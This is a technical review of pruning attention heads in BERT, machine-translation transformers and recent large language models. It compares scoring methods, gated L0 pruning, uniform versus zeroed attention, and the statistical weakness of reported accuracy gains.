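The 17.5% speedup is close to what one would expect from the share of parameters removed. Attention accounts for about a third of BERT's parameters, so deleting half the heads removes about a sixth of the model. If running time were proportional to the number of parameters, speed would rise by 20%. Pruning heads does not shrink the feed-forward networks, which take up much of the remaining time. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2020) identified these networks as the bottleneck when they profiled BERT-base in *Compressing Large-Scale Transformer-Based Models*.

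The speed and accuracy figures describe different models. On MultiNLI, BERT could lose 40% of its heads without much loss of accuracy, but the speed was measured on a model with 50% removed. That faster model would presumably have been less accurate on the same task.

### How others quote the result

Michel and colleagues write in their introduction that "the majority of heads must remain" to avoid a catastrophic drop. This is slightly too strong for the sentiment task, where BERT needed only 40% of its heads, but it describes the main experiments well. Michel's 2020 article concludes, in answer to its title, that several heads are generally better than one.

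In their survey of BERT compression, Ganesh and colleagues cite the same paper for a very different claim, that one or two heads per layer are enough for high accuracy. That would be 12 to 24 heads in BERT-base, whereas the joint pruning experiment left 86 on MultiNLI before accuracy fell noticeably. They apparently took the experiment that cut a single layer to one head, with all the other layers intact, as a result about the whole model. They also say that the original model has 16 heads per layer. That is true of the translation model and the larger BERT, but the BERT in these experiments has 12, as they state in their own description of BERT-base.

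One of the NeurIPS reviewers had seen the risk and called the single-head finding a "soundbite". The reviewer considered the 20% and 40% figures the real takeaway, but admitted that they were much less exciting.

Behnke and Heafield err in the other direction. They call the results "quite poor" and argue that pruning after training does worse than pruning during it. As evidence, they compare the large translation model, which lost 3 BLEU when 40% of its heads were removed, with a model that reportedly kept 85–90% of its score after losing the same share. But the second figure comes from the small German–English model, and it applies to the end of training as well as to earlier epochs. It is also the worse result, a loss of 10–15% compared with about 8% (3 points out of 36.05) for the large model. Pruning during training may well work better, but these numbers are not evidence for it.

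### Pruning today's language models without retraining

Researchers still use the gradient score. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), for instance, combines it with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention, to make pruning more stable. But the models are now much larger, and most write text instead of choosing a label.

The basic observation from 2019 has held up. Sheth, Assefa and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, masked heads one at a time and found that most heads in the middle layers had almost no effect on the loss. They used the median rather than the average because a few examples produced very large spikes in loss.

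Mishra removed heads from four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems that the models solve by writing out their reasoning. Accuracy changed little at first and then collapsed. It had halved by the time Mishra had removed 12–15% of the heads, which was 40 or 44 of the 336 in the smaller models and 118 of the 784 in the larger ones. The pruned models still formatted their answers correctly, so they had lost some of their ability to solve the problems.

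In many recent models, unlike in BERT, several heads share one set of keys and values, so Mishra could delete only a head's queries and its block of the output matrix.

Mishra ranked heads by how much the loss rose on the tokens of the written reasoning when a head's output was replaced by its average. Accuracy collapsed even sooner when the ranking used only the tokens of the final answer, and the two smaller models lost another 28 and 32 percentage points for the same number of heads removed. The reasoning usually contains the answer already, so the model can repeat it with near certainty, and the loss on the answer tokens is almost zero whichever head is missing. This problem doesn't arise for BERT, which gives its answer without any written reasoning.

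In one preliminary test, removing a single head from a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. No single removal in the 2019 translation encoder did nearly as much damage. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test, which had few control heads and did not distinguish failures to reason from failures to produce a readable answer.

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, found a less damaging way to remove heads. They left the lower layers alone and removed the queries and keys from every head in the top layers, for example in 8 of the 32 layers of LLaMA3.1-8B. A token in those layers no longer receives information from other tokens and only passes its own value through the output matrix. They then multiplied the result by a number between 0 and 1, chosen for each layer to give the best predictions on sample text. They did not change the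 other weights. The table gives average scores in per cent before and after pruning. Maths problems are shown separately but also count towards the text-generation average.

| Model | Heads removed | Multiple choice | Text generation | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 1/4 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 43.1 → 31.1 | 49.7 → 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1/4 | 65.7 → 64.6 | 39.1 → 32.0 | 36.5 → 23.9 |
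| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 67.6 → 66.8 | 49.3 → 38.2 | 78.3 → 62.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1/7 | 69.1 → 69.0 | 51.2 → 36.6 | 68.3 → 30.0 |

Judged by the multiple-choice scores alone, these heads would seem nearly useless. Liu and Liu attribute the difference partly to the length of the answers. A trivia answer takes about 16 tokens and a maths solution up to 256, and each wrong token can lead to an error in the next. This may also help explain why BERT, which only outputs a label, could do without twice as large a share of its heads as the translation model, though the two models differ in many other ways.

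Without the rescaling, LLaMA's average on text generation was 3.4% instead of 31.1%, while its multiple-choice average fell only from 64.0% to 60.4%. In three of the eight layers, the best multiplier was 0, which is the same as masking every head in the layer. When Liu and Liu removed the heads from the bottom eight layers instead, again without rescaling, the multiple-choice average dropped to 32.7%.

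Pruning heads saves a larger share of processing time on longer texts, because the work of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of the text's length. Pruning a quarter of LLaMA's heads cut processing time by about 4% for 1,024 tokens and by 16.7% for 65,536.

When few heads are removed, a good ranking can be hard to tell from a bad one. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores the heads of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with a method that accounts for how pairs of heads work together, which the gradient score does not. Yet when no more than 12% of the heads were removed, a random choice sometimes did better. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), however, random pruning cut the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy from 0.61 to 0.20 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, whereas removing heads that were redundant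 for a given benchmark preserved performance on it. The redundant heads for LAMBADA differed from those for predicting Wikipedia text, so a head that is redundant for one task may be needed for another.

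## Can switching off heads improve BERT?

Michel and colleagues asked how many heads BERT could lose before its accuracy fell. Kovaleva and colleagues reported that disabling certain heads made BERT more accurate, and called this a "frustratingly simple" way to improve it. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on seven GLUE tasks. Then, without further training, they disabled heads by making their attention uniform, either one head at a time or all twelve heads in a layer at once.

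On every task, disabling some heads raised the score. Disabling a single head raised it by at most 0.1 points on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, and 1.2 points on the paraphrase task MRPC. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on the entailment task RTE by 3.2 points, the largest gain in the study. Doing the same lowered scores by up to 0.2 points on MultiNLI and on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

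### The gains in numbers of answers

These scores come from GLUE's validation sets, which differ greatly in size. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) lists the sizes, so readers can convert the percentages into numbers of answers.

| Task | Examples | Intact BERT | Change | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, first layer disabled | 277 | 64.6% | +3.2 points | +9 |
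| MRPC, best head disabled | 408 | 82.3% | +1.2 | +5 |
| QNLI, largest loss | 5,463 | 84.4% | −0.2 | about −11 |
| MultiNLI, largest loss | 9,815 | 78.6% | −0.2 | about −20 |

The MRPC row lists the gain as accuracy, but this is an assumption. Kovaleva and colleagues report both accuracy and F1 for this task and don't specify which one rose. F1 combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds.

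The biggest gain in the study is nine more correct answers. For a gain of nine, McNemar's statistic is 81 divided by the number of questions that only one of the two models gets right. It reaches 3.84, the threshold for p < 0.05, only if there are at most 21 such questions, and Kovaleva and colleagues don't report this number. Sajjad and colleagues ran the same test on a larger change in RTE, a loss of 5.05 points or 14 answers, and found it was not significant. But they compared two separately fine-tuned models, which probably disagreed more often than a model and a copy of it with one layer disabled.

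The first layer was also selected because disabling it gave the best result of the twelve layers, on the same 277 questions used to report its score. With a correction for twelve tests, the gain would be statistically significant only if disabling the layer had fixed nine wrong answers and introduced no new errors.

Chance alone could produce a gain of this size. Suppose that disabling a layer has no real effect on accuracy but flips 30 of the 277 answers, each as likely to become right as to become wrong. The net change then has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 answers. The best of twelve such layers would on average be 1.63 standard deviations above zero, which is nine answers. With 20 flipped answers instead of 30, it would be seven. (This treats the twelve layers as independent, which they are not quite.)

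Picking the best of 144 heads makes it even easier to find a gain by chance. If disabling a head flips only five of MRPC's 408 answers at random, all five will change from wrong to right in one case out of 32. Four or five of the 144 heads would then match the reported gain of five answers without being harmful. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest reliably detectable difference on MRPC to be 1.62 points, even with a test set four times as large.

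On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score on average, which is harder to attribute to selection. But these comparisons all share one baseline, as they did in the translation encoder. If the intact model narrowly missed a few questions, almost any small disturbance could correct some of its answers.

The intact model's score on RTE was also low. Always giving the more frequent answer scores about 53%, and Kovaleva and colleagues' BERT scored 64.6%, or 179 right answers. Disabling the first layer raised that to 188, the same number that Sajjad and colleagues' intact BERT-base got right on the same questions (67.87%). Sajjad and colleagues' intact models also scored much higher on MultiNLI (84.0% against 78.6%) and QNLI (91.1% against 84.4%). So the 3.2-point gain on RTE may only have made up for a poor round of fine-tuning.

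Fine-tuning on RTE is known to give inconsistent results. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large on it 625 times, changing only the random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. The best run scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70%. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed to learn the task. Kovaleva and colleagues don't mention repeating their fine-tuning, so a gain of 3.2 points in one model could easily be absent in another trained with different seeds.

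Some outside evidence supports the idea that BERT's early attention is dispensable. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, used BERT's vectors to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Making attention uniform in the early layers improved both these predictions and the model's performance on tests of syntax. However, they also replaced the value matrices, and they used a pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning it on a GLUE task.

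### Five patterns and two semantic heads

Kovaleva and colleagues had a second reason to think BERT has too many heads. For a given input, a head's attention weights form a square grid, with a row for each token the head updates and a column for each token it attends to. They found five recurring patterns in these grids.

| Pattern | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|
| Vertical | Mainly to the markers that BERT's input has at the start and after each sentence |
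| Diagonal | To the previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of the two |
| Block | To tokens in the same sentence, when the input has two |
| Heterogeneous | Varies with the input and has no fixed shape |

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 grids by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. The share classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP, a set of paired questions from Quora. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could capture any linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and markers. Because the same few patterns recur across heads, they conclude that many heads are redundant.

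The grids don't fully support that conclusion, because they don't show what information a head passes on. For example, if two heads both attend to the previous token, one could pass on its grammatical number and the other its topic, and the model might need both.

They also searched pre-trained BERT for heads that track semantic roles. They used FrameNet, a database that labels the participants in the situation a word describes, such as the buyer and seller for *sell*. In 473 short sentences, they measured every head's attention between such words and their participants, leaving out pairs of neighbouring words. Two heads stood out, with average scores of 0.201 and 0.209. In *He was becoming agitated*, both gave *he* a high weight when updating *agitated*.

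Disabling either head in the fine-tuned models did not lower accuracy on any task. Kovaleva and colleagues infer that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information. But they left the other head active each time, and it may have done the same job. The evidence that the heads are specialised is also weak. Both scores are above the 99th percentile for all heads, but one or two of any 144 heads always will be.

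A different pair of heads did matter for both STS-B and RTE. In a random set of inputs, these heads gave high weights to words that appear in both sentences. The models were therefore probably matching words to decide whether the sentences were similar (STS-B) or whether one followed from the other (RTE).

### Removing every head of one type

If heads with the same pattern are duplicates, removing one of them reveals little about whether the model needs the pattern. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) removed all the heads that shared a pattern at once. They used BERT-large, which has 384 heads, fine-tuned on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. A clustering algorithm sorted the heads into four types by how much attention they gave to markers, to punctuation and to tokens at different distances. Heads of one type, called "dense",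 spread their attention widely.

Guan and colleagues then set the attention weights of all heads of one type to either zero or a uniform value, without retraining the model. The intact model's accuracy was 82.9%.

| Type | Share of heads | Accuracy when zeroed | Accuracy when uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Diagonal | 26% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | 73.3% | 9.1% |
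| Vertical | 13% | 81.4% | 53.2% |

The model hardly works without its diagonal heads. The number of missing heads can't be the reason, because there are about as many dense heads, and zeroing those lowered the score by only 3 points. Zeroing all 51 vertical heads lowered it by 1.4. The heads' positions may be part of the reason, as the dense heads are mostly in the early layers, while diagonal heads occur in almost every layer. The model may well have more diagonal heads than it needs, but it does need some of them.

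The last column is relevant to Kovaleva and colleagues' method, which uses uniform attention. In this experiment, uniform attention did more damage than zeroing for all four types, although they chose it for "maintaining the information flow" of the model, which makes it sound milder.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that in BERT-base the markers between sentences receive large attention weights but have short value vectors, so a head that attends mostly to them outputs very little. This probably explains the result for vertical heads. For example, a head might give a weight of 0.91 to a marker with a value of 0.1, and 0.01 to each of nine words with a value of 4. Its output is 0.091 + 0.36, or about 0.45. Zeroing the head changes the output by 0.45, whereas uniform attention raises it to 3.61, which is a change about seven times as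 large (3.16).

Researchers who call zeroing a head's output the harsher treatment are often comparing it with something other than uniform attention. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares it with replacing the output by its average over a set of reference texts. Later layers were trained on outputs like that average, while uniform attention can produce an output they never received in training.

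Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced the attention pattern each head computes with that head's average pattern. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a classifier on top. Replacing the patterns of every head in RoBERTa-base (a model with BERT's design but better training) lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 78% to 69%, while zeroing the heads lowered it to 66%. With half of the heads replaced, most models lost little accuracy, and BERT-base sometimes did slightly better. These results are averages over three random seeds, so they are better evidence than a single run that a model can do without much of its learned attention, but they don't show that deleting those heads would help.

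### Disabling a layer and removing it

When all the heads in a layer have uniform attention, the weights no longer depend on the query, so the layer's attention adds the same vector, a kind of summary of the whole input, to every token. The feed-forward network then processes each token as usual. The RTE result therefore doesn't show that BERT can work without its first layer, or even without exchanging information between tokens there.

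The query, key, value and output matrices of a BERT layer are all the same size, and the feed-forward network has as many parameters as eight of them. That gives the following shares, leaving out a few small groups of parameters.

| Treatment of one layer | What stays in use | Share of the layer no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention in all heads | Values, output matrix, feed-forward network | 1/6 |
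| Zeroing all heads | Feed-forward network | 1/3 |
| Removing the layer | Nothing | All of it |

Sajjad and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Poor Man's BERT*, removed whole layers from the pre-trained model and then fine-tuned what was left so the remaining layers could adapt. Without its top six layers, BERT-base lost 2.9 points on average across the tasks. Removing layers from the bottom was the worst of the strategies they tried. This is compatible with the result of Kovaleva and colleagues, who did something different to the first layer and did not show that it does harm.

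RTE was also erratic here. BERT scored 67.87% with all twelve layers, 62.82% without the top two, 67.87% again without the top four, and 64.98% without the top six. It is hard to believe that removing two layers reduces the number of correct answers by 14 and removing two more fully reverses the drop.

Fine-tuning after the removal matters. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) reports that dropping layers from a transformer works poorly unless the model was trained with some layers missing.

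### Better ways of choosing BERT's heads

Two other studies searched more carefully for heads that BERT could do without. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, addressed a weakness of Michel and colleagues' gradient score, which uses the slope of the loss only at the point where every head is fully active. They scaled all the attention weights in a layer from 0 up to their normal values in 20 steps and averaged the slopes along the way. Multiplying each weight by its average slope gives its attribution, an estimate of how much it contributed to the prediction. A head's importance is its largest attribution in an example, averaged over 200 held-out examples. Because this method scales all the heads in a layer together, it should also be better at detecting two heads in the same layer that can each make up for the other's removal.

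The two scores performed about equally well at most pruning levels. When only 10% of BERT-base's heads were left (about 14), accuracy on MultiNLI was roughly 60% with the new score and 40% with the gradient score. Guessing would get a third of the answers right, so neither pruned model was very useful.

Hao and colleagues also report that BERT reached nearly 97% accuracy when they kept the heads with the highest attributions in each layer, and that accuracy collapsed when they removed just the top two per layer. However, they computed the attributions in this test from the correct answer, and keeping the heads that favour that answer makes the model give it more often. Heads can only be selected this way for questions whose answers are already known.

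McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil (2019), in *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models*, used training to select which heads to switch off. They attached a gate to every head of a fine-tuned BERT-large and trained only the gates, with a penalty for each one that stayed open. The task was SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Performance was measured by F1, which here is the overlap between the words of the predicted and correct answers.

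The gates removed 44.3% of the heads, or about 170 of 384. F1 fell from 84.6 to 84.2, and processing time fell by 16%. The share of heads removed was larger than the 40% that BERT-base could lose on MultiNLI with the gradient score, even though McCarley and colleagues consider their task harder to compress. In their own comparison on BERT-base, trained gates also did better than the gradient score. An advantage of gates is that they are trained together, so one can stay open because another has closed.

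The model was still slightly worse than the original, even with carefully chosen heads. Heavier pruning, which also removed most of the feed-forward units, lowered F1 to 67.8. Training the remaining weights for one more epoch raised it to 81.5, which shows how much the results of pruning depend on retraining.

### Gains on separate test data

Later work on larger models has also reported gains from removing heads, with the same problem in how the heads were chosen. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four language models and found gains on a set of 500 maths problems. One removal raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. But they picked the best head for each category using the same problems they scored it on, and each category contains only a fraction of the 500.

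Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, chose which heads to remove using one set of examples and tested the choice on another. They zeroed each head of three models with about 3 billion parameters and shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every combination of up to three of these and selected the best one for the test. Accuracy rose for all three models on all four tasks, by between 1.3 and 13.1 points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where one model went from 704 right answers out of 1,000 to 835. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain gains in all twelve cases.

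So removing heads can improve a trained model on a given task. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that zeroing a few selected heads raised accuracy on some tasks, but accuracy collapsed once the number of zeroed heads passed a threshold.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter also worked out how training could produce a harmful head. In their simplified model, two tasks share an input *u*, which is either 1 or −1. The model should ignore *u* in task A and multiply it by *a* in task B. If it multiplies *u* by *c* in both tasks, the squared errors are *c*² and (*a* − *c*)², and their sum is smallest at *c* = *a*/2. Each task then has an error of *a*²/4. They proved that training can concentrate this compromise in one head. Removing that head reduces the error on task A to zero but raises the error on task B to *a*², four times as large as before.

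This explanation fits a general-purpose model better than Kovaleva and colleagues' BERT, which was fine-tuned for a single task. In that model, the conflict would have to be left over from pre-training after three epochs of fine-tuning on a small dataset. That is possible for RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, but nine answers are too few to tell.

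## How does gated pruning choose heads, and how many does it leave?

Most of the experiments so far left the model's other weights alone. Voita and colleagues instead kept training a translation model while closing its heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty to the loss for gates that stayed open. A layer with gates computes

Concat(g₁ · head₁, …, g₈ · head₈) W

The gate sits in the same place as Michel and colleagues' multiplier ξ, but training changes the gate's value. That value is the same for every sentence, so if a gate closes, the model no longer uses that head for any sentence, and the head can be deleted.

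### Why training can't minimise a count of open gates

The obvious penalty is the number of nonzero gates, called the L₀ norm. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, so it can't minimise this count, which stays the same when a gate falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and drops only when the gate reaches exactly 0.

A penalty on the size of the gates would provide a gradient for training, but it would also weaken useful heads. Training could even reduce the penalty without changing a head's contribution, because a gate of 0.01 followed by an output matrix with entries 100 times larger gives the same result as a gate of 1.

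Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, avoided the problem by making each gate random and penalising the probability that it is open, which changes smoothly during training. In their experiments on image classifiers, each gate controlled a neuron or a feature map. Voita and colleagues applied the method to whole attention heads.

### Sample, stretch and clip

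Each gate has one trainable number, log α. The higher it is, the more likely the gate is to be open. For every batch of training sentences, the program draws a new value for each gate in three steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + log α) / β), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The result lies strictly between 0 and 1. A smaller β moves it closer to one of the two ends.
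2. **Stretch.** Compute s(ζ − γ) + γ, which widens the range from (0, 1) to (γ, ζ). Here γ is slightly below 0 and ζ slightly above 1.
3. **Clip.** Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The stretching lets s reach exactly 0, which turns a head fully off. Without it, s could only come very close to 0. The result is called the Hard Concrete distribution.

Louizos and colleagues used β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1 in all their experiments. Voita and colleagues don't list their constants, so the example below uses these. The stretched value is then 1.2s − 0.1, and the gate is closed whenever s is at most 1/12. The probability that it is open has a simple formula:

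P(gate open) = sigmoid(log α − β ln(−γ/ζ)) = sigmoid(log α + 1.60)

By symmetry, the probability that the gate is exactly 1 is sigmoid(log α − 1.60). The table shows three gates with different parameters, first for the same random draw, u = 0.3, and then with the probabilities over all possible draws.

| log α | s | Stretched | Gate | P(exactly 0) | P(in between) | P(exactly 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
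| −3 | 0.003 | −0.096 | 0 | 80.2% | 18.8% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 16.8% | 66.4% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 0.962 | 1.054 | 1 | 1.0% | 18.8% | 80.2% |

The expected number of open gates is 0.198 + 0.832 + 0.990, or about 2.02 out of three.

All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on log α. For a given u, the gate is an ordinary function of log α, so training can compute how the translation loss would change with log α. In the middle row, raising log α from 0 to 0.1 while keeping u = 0.3 raises the gate from 0.163 to 0.195.

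### Why the gates end up fully open or closed

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

translation loss + λ × (expected number of open gates)

The number λ sets the penalty for keeping a head. With λ = 0.1, the three gates in the example add about 0.2 to the loss. Voita and colleagues trained with several values of λ to get models with different numbers of heads.

Almost every gate ended up either nearly always exactly 0 or nearly always exactly 1. This is a little surprising, because the penalty is the same for a gate of 0.5 as for a gate of 1. Voita and colleagues attribute it to the random draws of gate values. A gate with log α = 0 multiplies its head's output by a different number in every batch, which makes that output unreliable for later layers. The output is steady only if log α is very high, so that the gate is nearly always 1, or very low, so that it is nearly always 0.

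The formula for the penalty suggests a further reason. If p is the probability that a gate is open, the slope of the penalty with respect to log α is λp(1 − p). That is 0.14λ at log α = 0 and 0.01λ at log α = 3, so the penalty pushes an intermediate gate towards closing about 14 times as hard as an open one. A nearly closed gate is also hard to reopen. When clipping sets a gate to 0 or 1, a tiny change in log α doesn't change the gate, so the translation loss has zero slope. At log α = −3, clipping does this in 81% of batches.

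After training, Voita and colleagues fixed each gate at 0 or 1, whichever was more probable, leaving an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. Louizos and colleagues' rule leaves out the noise but allows values between 0 and 1, so a gate with log α = 0 would become 0.5.

### Pruning the encoder alone

Voita and colleagues first trained transformer-base models to convergence on English–Russian translation. They trained one on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, and another on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles. They then added gates to each model's 48 encoder self-attention heads, froze the decoder, and continued training the encoder and the gates.

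Freezing the decoder prevented it from taking over the work of the closed heads. The rest of the encoder, including the feed-forward networks and the remaining heads, could still do so.

The WMT model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 of its 48 heads left. The subtitle model lost only 0.25 BLEU with four heads left. Four heads can't cover six encoder layers, so at least two layers had no attention heads left. The subtitle sentences average 8 tokens, against 24 for WMT, so an encoder probably has fewer relationships between words to track.

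Both losses are smaller than 0.27 BLEU, a difference at which Kocmi and colleagues estimate that BLEU predicts human preference no better than chance. But Voita and colleagues don't report repeated runs, significance tests, or a control in which the full model trains for the same extra time with all its heads. That control would have been a fairer baseline, though the full model had already converged and might not have improved much.

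### Pruning all three kinds of attention

Voita and colleagues then added gates to all 144 heads. The table gives BLEU scores for the pruned models and for models they trained from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Data | Heads left | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, trained from scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 144 (full model) | 29.6 | – | – |
| | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 | 0.15 |
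| | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 | 0.41 |
| | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 | 0.50 |
| | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 | 0.49 |
| Subtitles | 144 (full model) | 32.4 | – | – |
| | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 | 0.01 |
| | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 | 0.25 |
| | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 | 0.43 |

On WMT, the model could lose nearly half its heads without a lower score. With 26 heads left, or 18%, it lost 0.7 BLEU. (The remaining heads are not spread evenly over the three kinds of attention, and encoder self-attention loses the most.)

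The subtitle scores hardly depend on the number of heads. The model with 28 heads scored slightly higher than the one with 104, so the missing heads probably didn't cause the loss of about 0.15 BLEU. The cause could be training with the penalty or variation between runs.

These models lost a far larger share of their heads than Michel and colleagues' translation model, from which only 20% could be removed without much harm. Retraining is an obvious explanation, but the two experiments also differ in model size, language pair and the method of choosing heads.

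### The same architectures trained from scratch

Starting with 144 heads helped, even though 26 are enough for a score of 28.90. Models that had few heads from the start scored lower than the pruned ones in all seven comparisons, by up to 0.5 BLEU. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few of them.

Extra training could also explain part of the difference. The pruned models had a full round of training before pruning began, and the paper doesn't specify how long the small models trained. The seven comparisons are also not independent, because all the pruned models for a dataset come from the same full model.

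The small models did well. One built with 26 heads instead of 144 scored 28.41, 1.2 points below the full model. Its layout came from the pruned model, though, so finding it required training and pruning a large model first. Behnke and Heafield ran a cruder test on English–German translation, training versions of transformer-big with fewer heads in every layer and keeping each head 64 numbers wide. Averaged over three test sets, sixteen heads per layer scored 30.1 BLEU, eight scored 30.4, four scored 29.8 and two scored 29.5. Training a model without most of its heads therefore seems to lower the score only a little, and training with them and pruning them afterwards recovers part of that loss.

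### A different gate on English–German

*Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, first posted in April 2019) uses gates that involve no randomness. Each gate is a step function of a trainable number w, equal to 1 when w is positive and 0 otherwise. A step has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the method adds a sawtooth with 100,000 teeth per unit of w. Each tooth rises with a slope of 1 to a height of 0.00001, so the gate's value barely changes, but its slope becomes 1 almost everywhere and gradient descent can adjust w.

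They also use a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the share of the model still in use and a target share, instead of a penalty for each head. This lets the user choose roughly how much of the model to keep.

They applied the method mainly to image models, but also to a translation transformer with 144 heads, which they trained from scratch. The full model scored 27.32 BLEU on newstest2014. It scored 27.26 with 119 heads left and 27.14 with 56 (39%). The loss of 0.18 with 56 heads is close to the 0.24 that Voita and colleagues' WMT model lost with 58, even though the two studies used different gates and target languages.

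### A failed reproduction

Behnke and Heafield had much less success with Voita and colleagues' code. They trained a transformer-base English-to-German model and pruned all three kinds of attention, following the published training scripts. The averages in the table cover the WMT test sets from 2014, 2015 and 2016.

| λ | Heads removed | Heads left (approx.) | BLEU, 2014 test set | Average BLEU | Change in average |
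|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0% | 144 | 26.7 | 30.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 22% | 112 | 26.4 | 30.0 | −0.3 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 68 | 25.1 | 28.3 | −2.0 |
| 0.15 | 67% | 48 | 23.5 | 26.0 | −4.3 |

Behnke and Heafield continued training for as long as they had trained the full model, but the scores did not recover. They also tried other learning rates and schedules, without success.

The size of the model and the code were the same as in the original study, but several other things differed.

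| | Voita and colleagues | Behnke and Heafield |
|---|---|---|
| Target language | Russian | German |
| Training pairs | 2.5 million (WMT) | 4.56 million (WMT 2017) |
| Vocabulary | About 32,000 tokens | 36,000 subwords |
| Values of λ | Not listed | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 |

The language pair is unlikely to explain Behnke and Heafield's larger loss. On the same 2014 English-to-German test set, Kim and colleagues lost 0.18 BLEU with 56 heads left, while Behnke and Heafield lost 1.6 with 68. A lack of heads is also an unlikely cause. Behnke and Heafield's transformer-big with two heads per layer, or 36 in all, averaged 29.5 on the same three test sets, more than a point above their pruned model, which had more heads.

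The problem was therefore more likely in the training than in the heads. Perhaps the penalty closed the gates faster than the other weights could adapt, or a setting that suited the Russian data did not suit the German. These explanations are hard to check without Voita and colleagues' values of λ. The failure doesn't refute their English–Russian results, but it shows that running the code on a new dataset is not enough to get similar ones.

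### Pruning early in training

Behnke and Heafield's own method removes heads long before the model has finished training. It draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small part whose starting weights happen to be good, and that this part could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. They looked for heads of this kind as follows:

1. Train the full model briefly and save a copy of its weights.
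2. Train it a little further and remove the least confident heads.
3. Reset the remaining weights to the saved copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until few enough heads are left, then train the model fully.

A head's confidence is its largest attention weight for each token, averaged over the tokens in a set of sentences. If a head's largest weights for three tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its confidence is 0.8. Confidence is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure whether the model uses the head's output. Voita and colleagues found one head in the first encoder layer that was very important to the model's predictions despite its low confidence, and pruning the least confident heads would tend to remove it.

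On Turkish–English translation, Behnke and Heafield started from a transformer-big with 144 heads, because they had already found that eight per layer were enough. They removed eight heads in each round. The full model averaged 22.6 BLEU over three test sets. The average was 0.3 higher with 72 heads left, 0.1 higher with 48, 0.1 lower with 40, and 0.6 lower with 32.

The model with 40 heads translated a test set 1.5 times as fast as the full model on a GPU, although it had only about 5% fewer parameters. Removing half of BERT's heads sped it up by at most 17.5%. Pruning heads saves more time in translation, probably because the decoder runs its attention again for every token it generates.

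They also pruned a small English–German model with 48 encoder heads. Its decoder used a faster recurrent unit instead of self-attention, so they pruned only the encoder. They then trained models with the same layout from new random weights, as Voita and colleagues had done. The changes are averages over four test sets.

| Encoder heads left | Change in BLEU, early pruning | Change in BLEU, new random weights |
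|---|---|---|
| 21 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 18 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 15 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 12 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 6 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

The pruned models scored higher at every size. As pruning removes more heads, the gap grows only to 0.4 and then shrinks back to 0.2, although Behnke and Heafield say that it widens.

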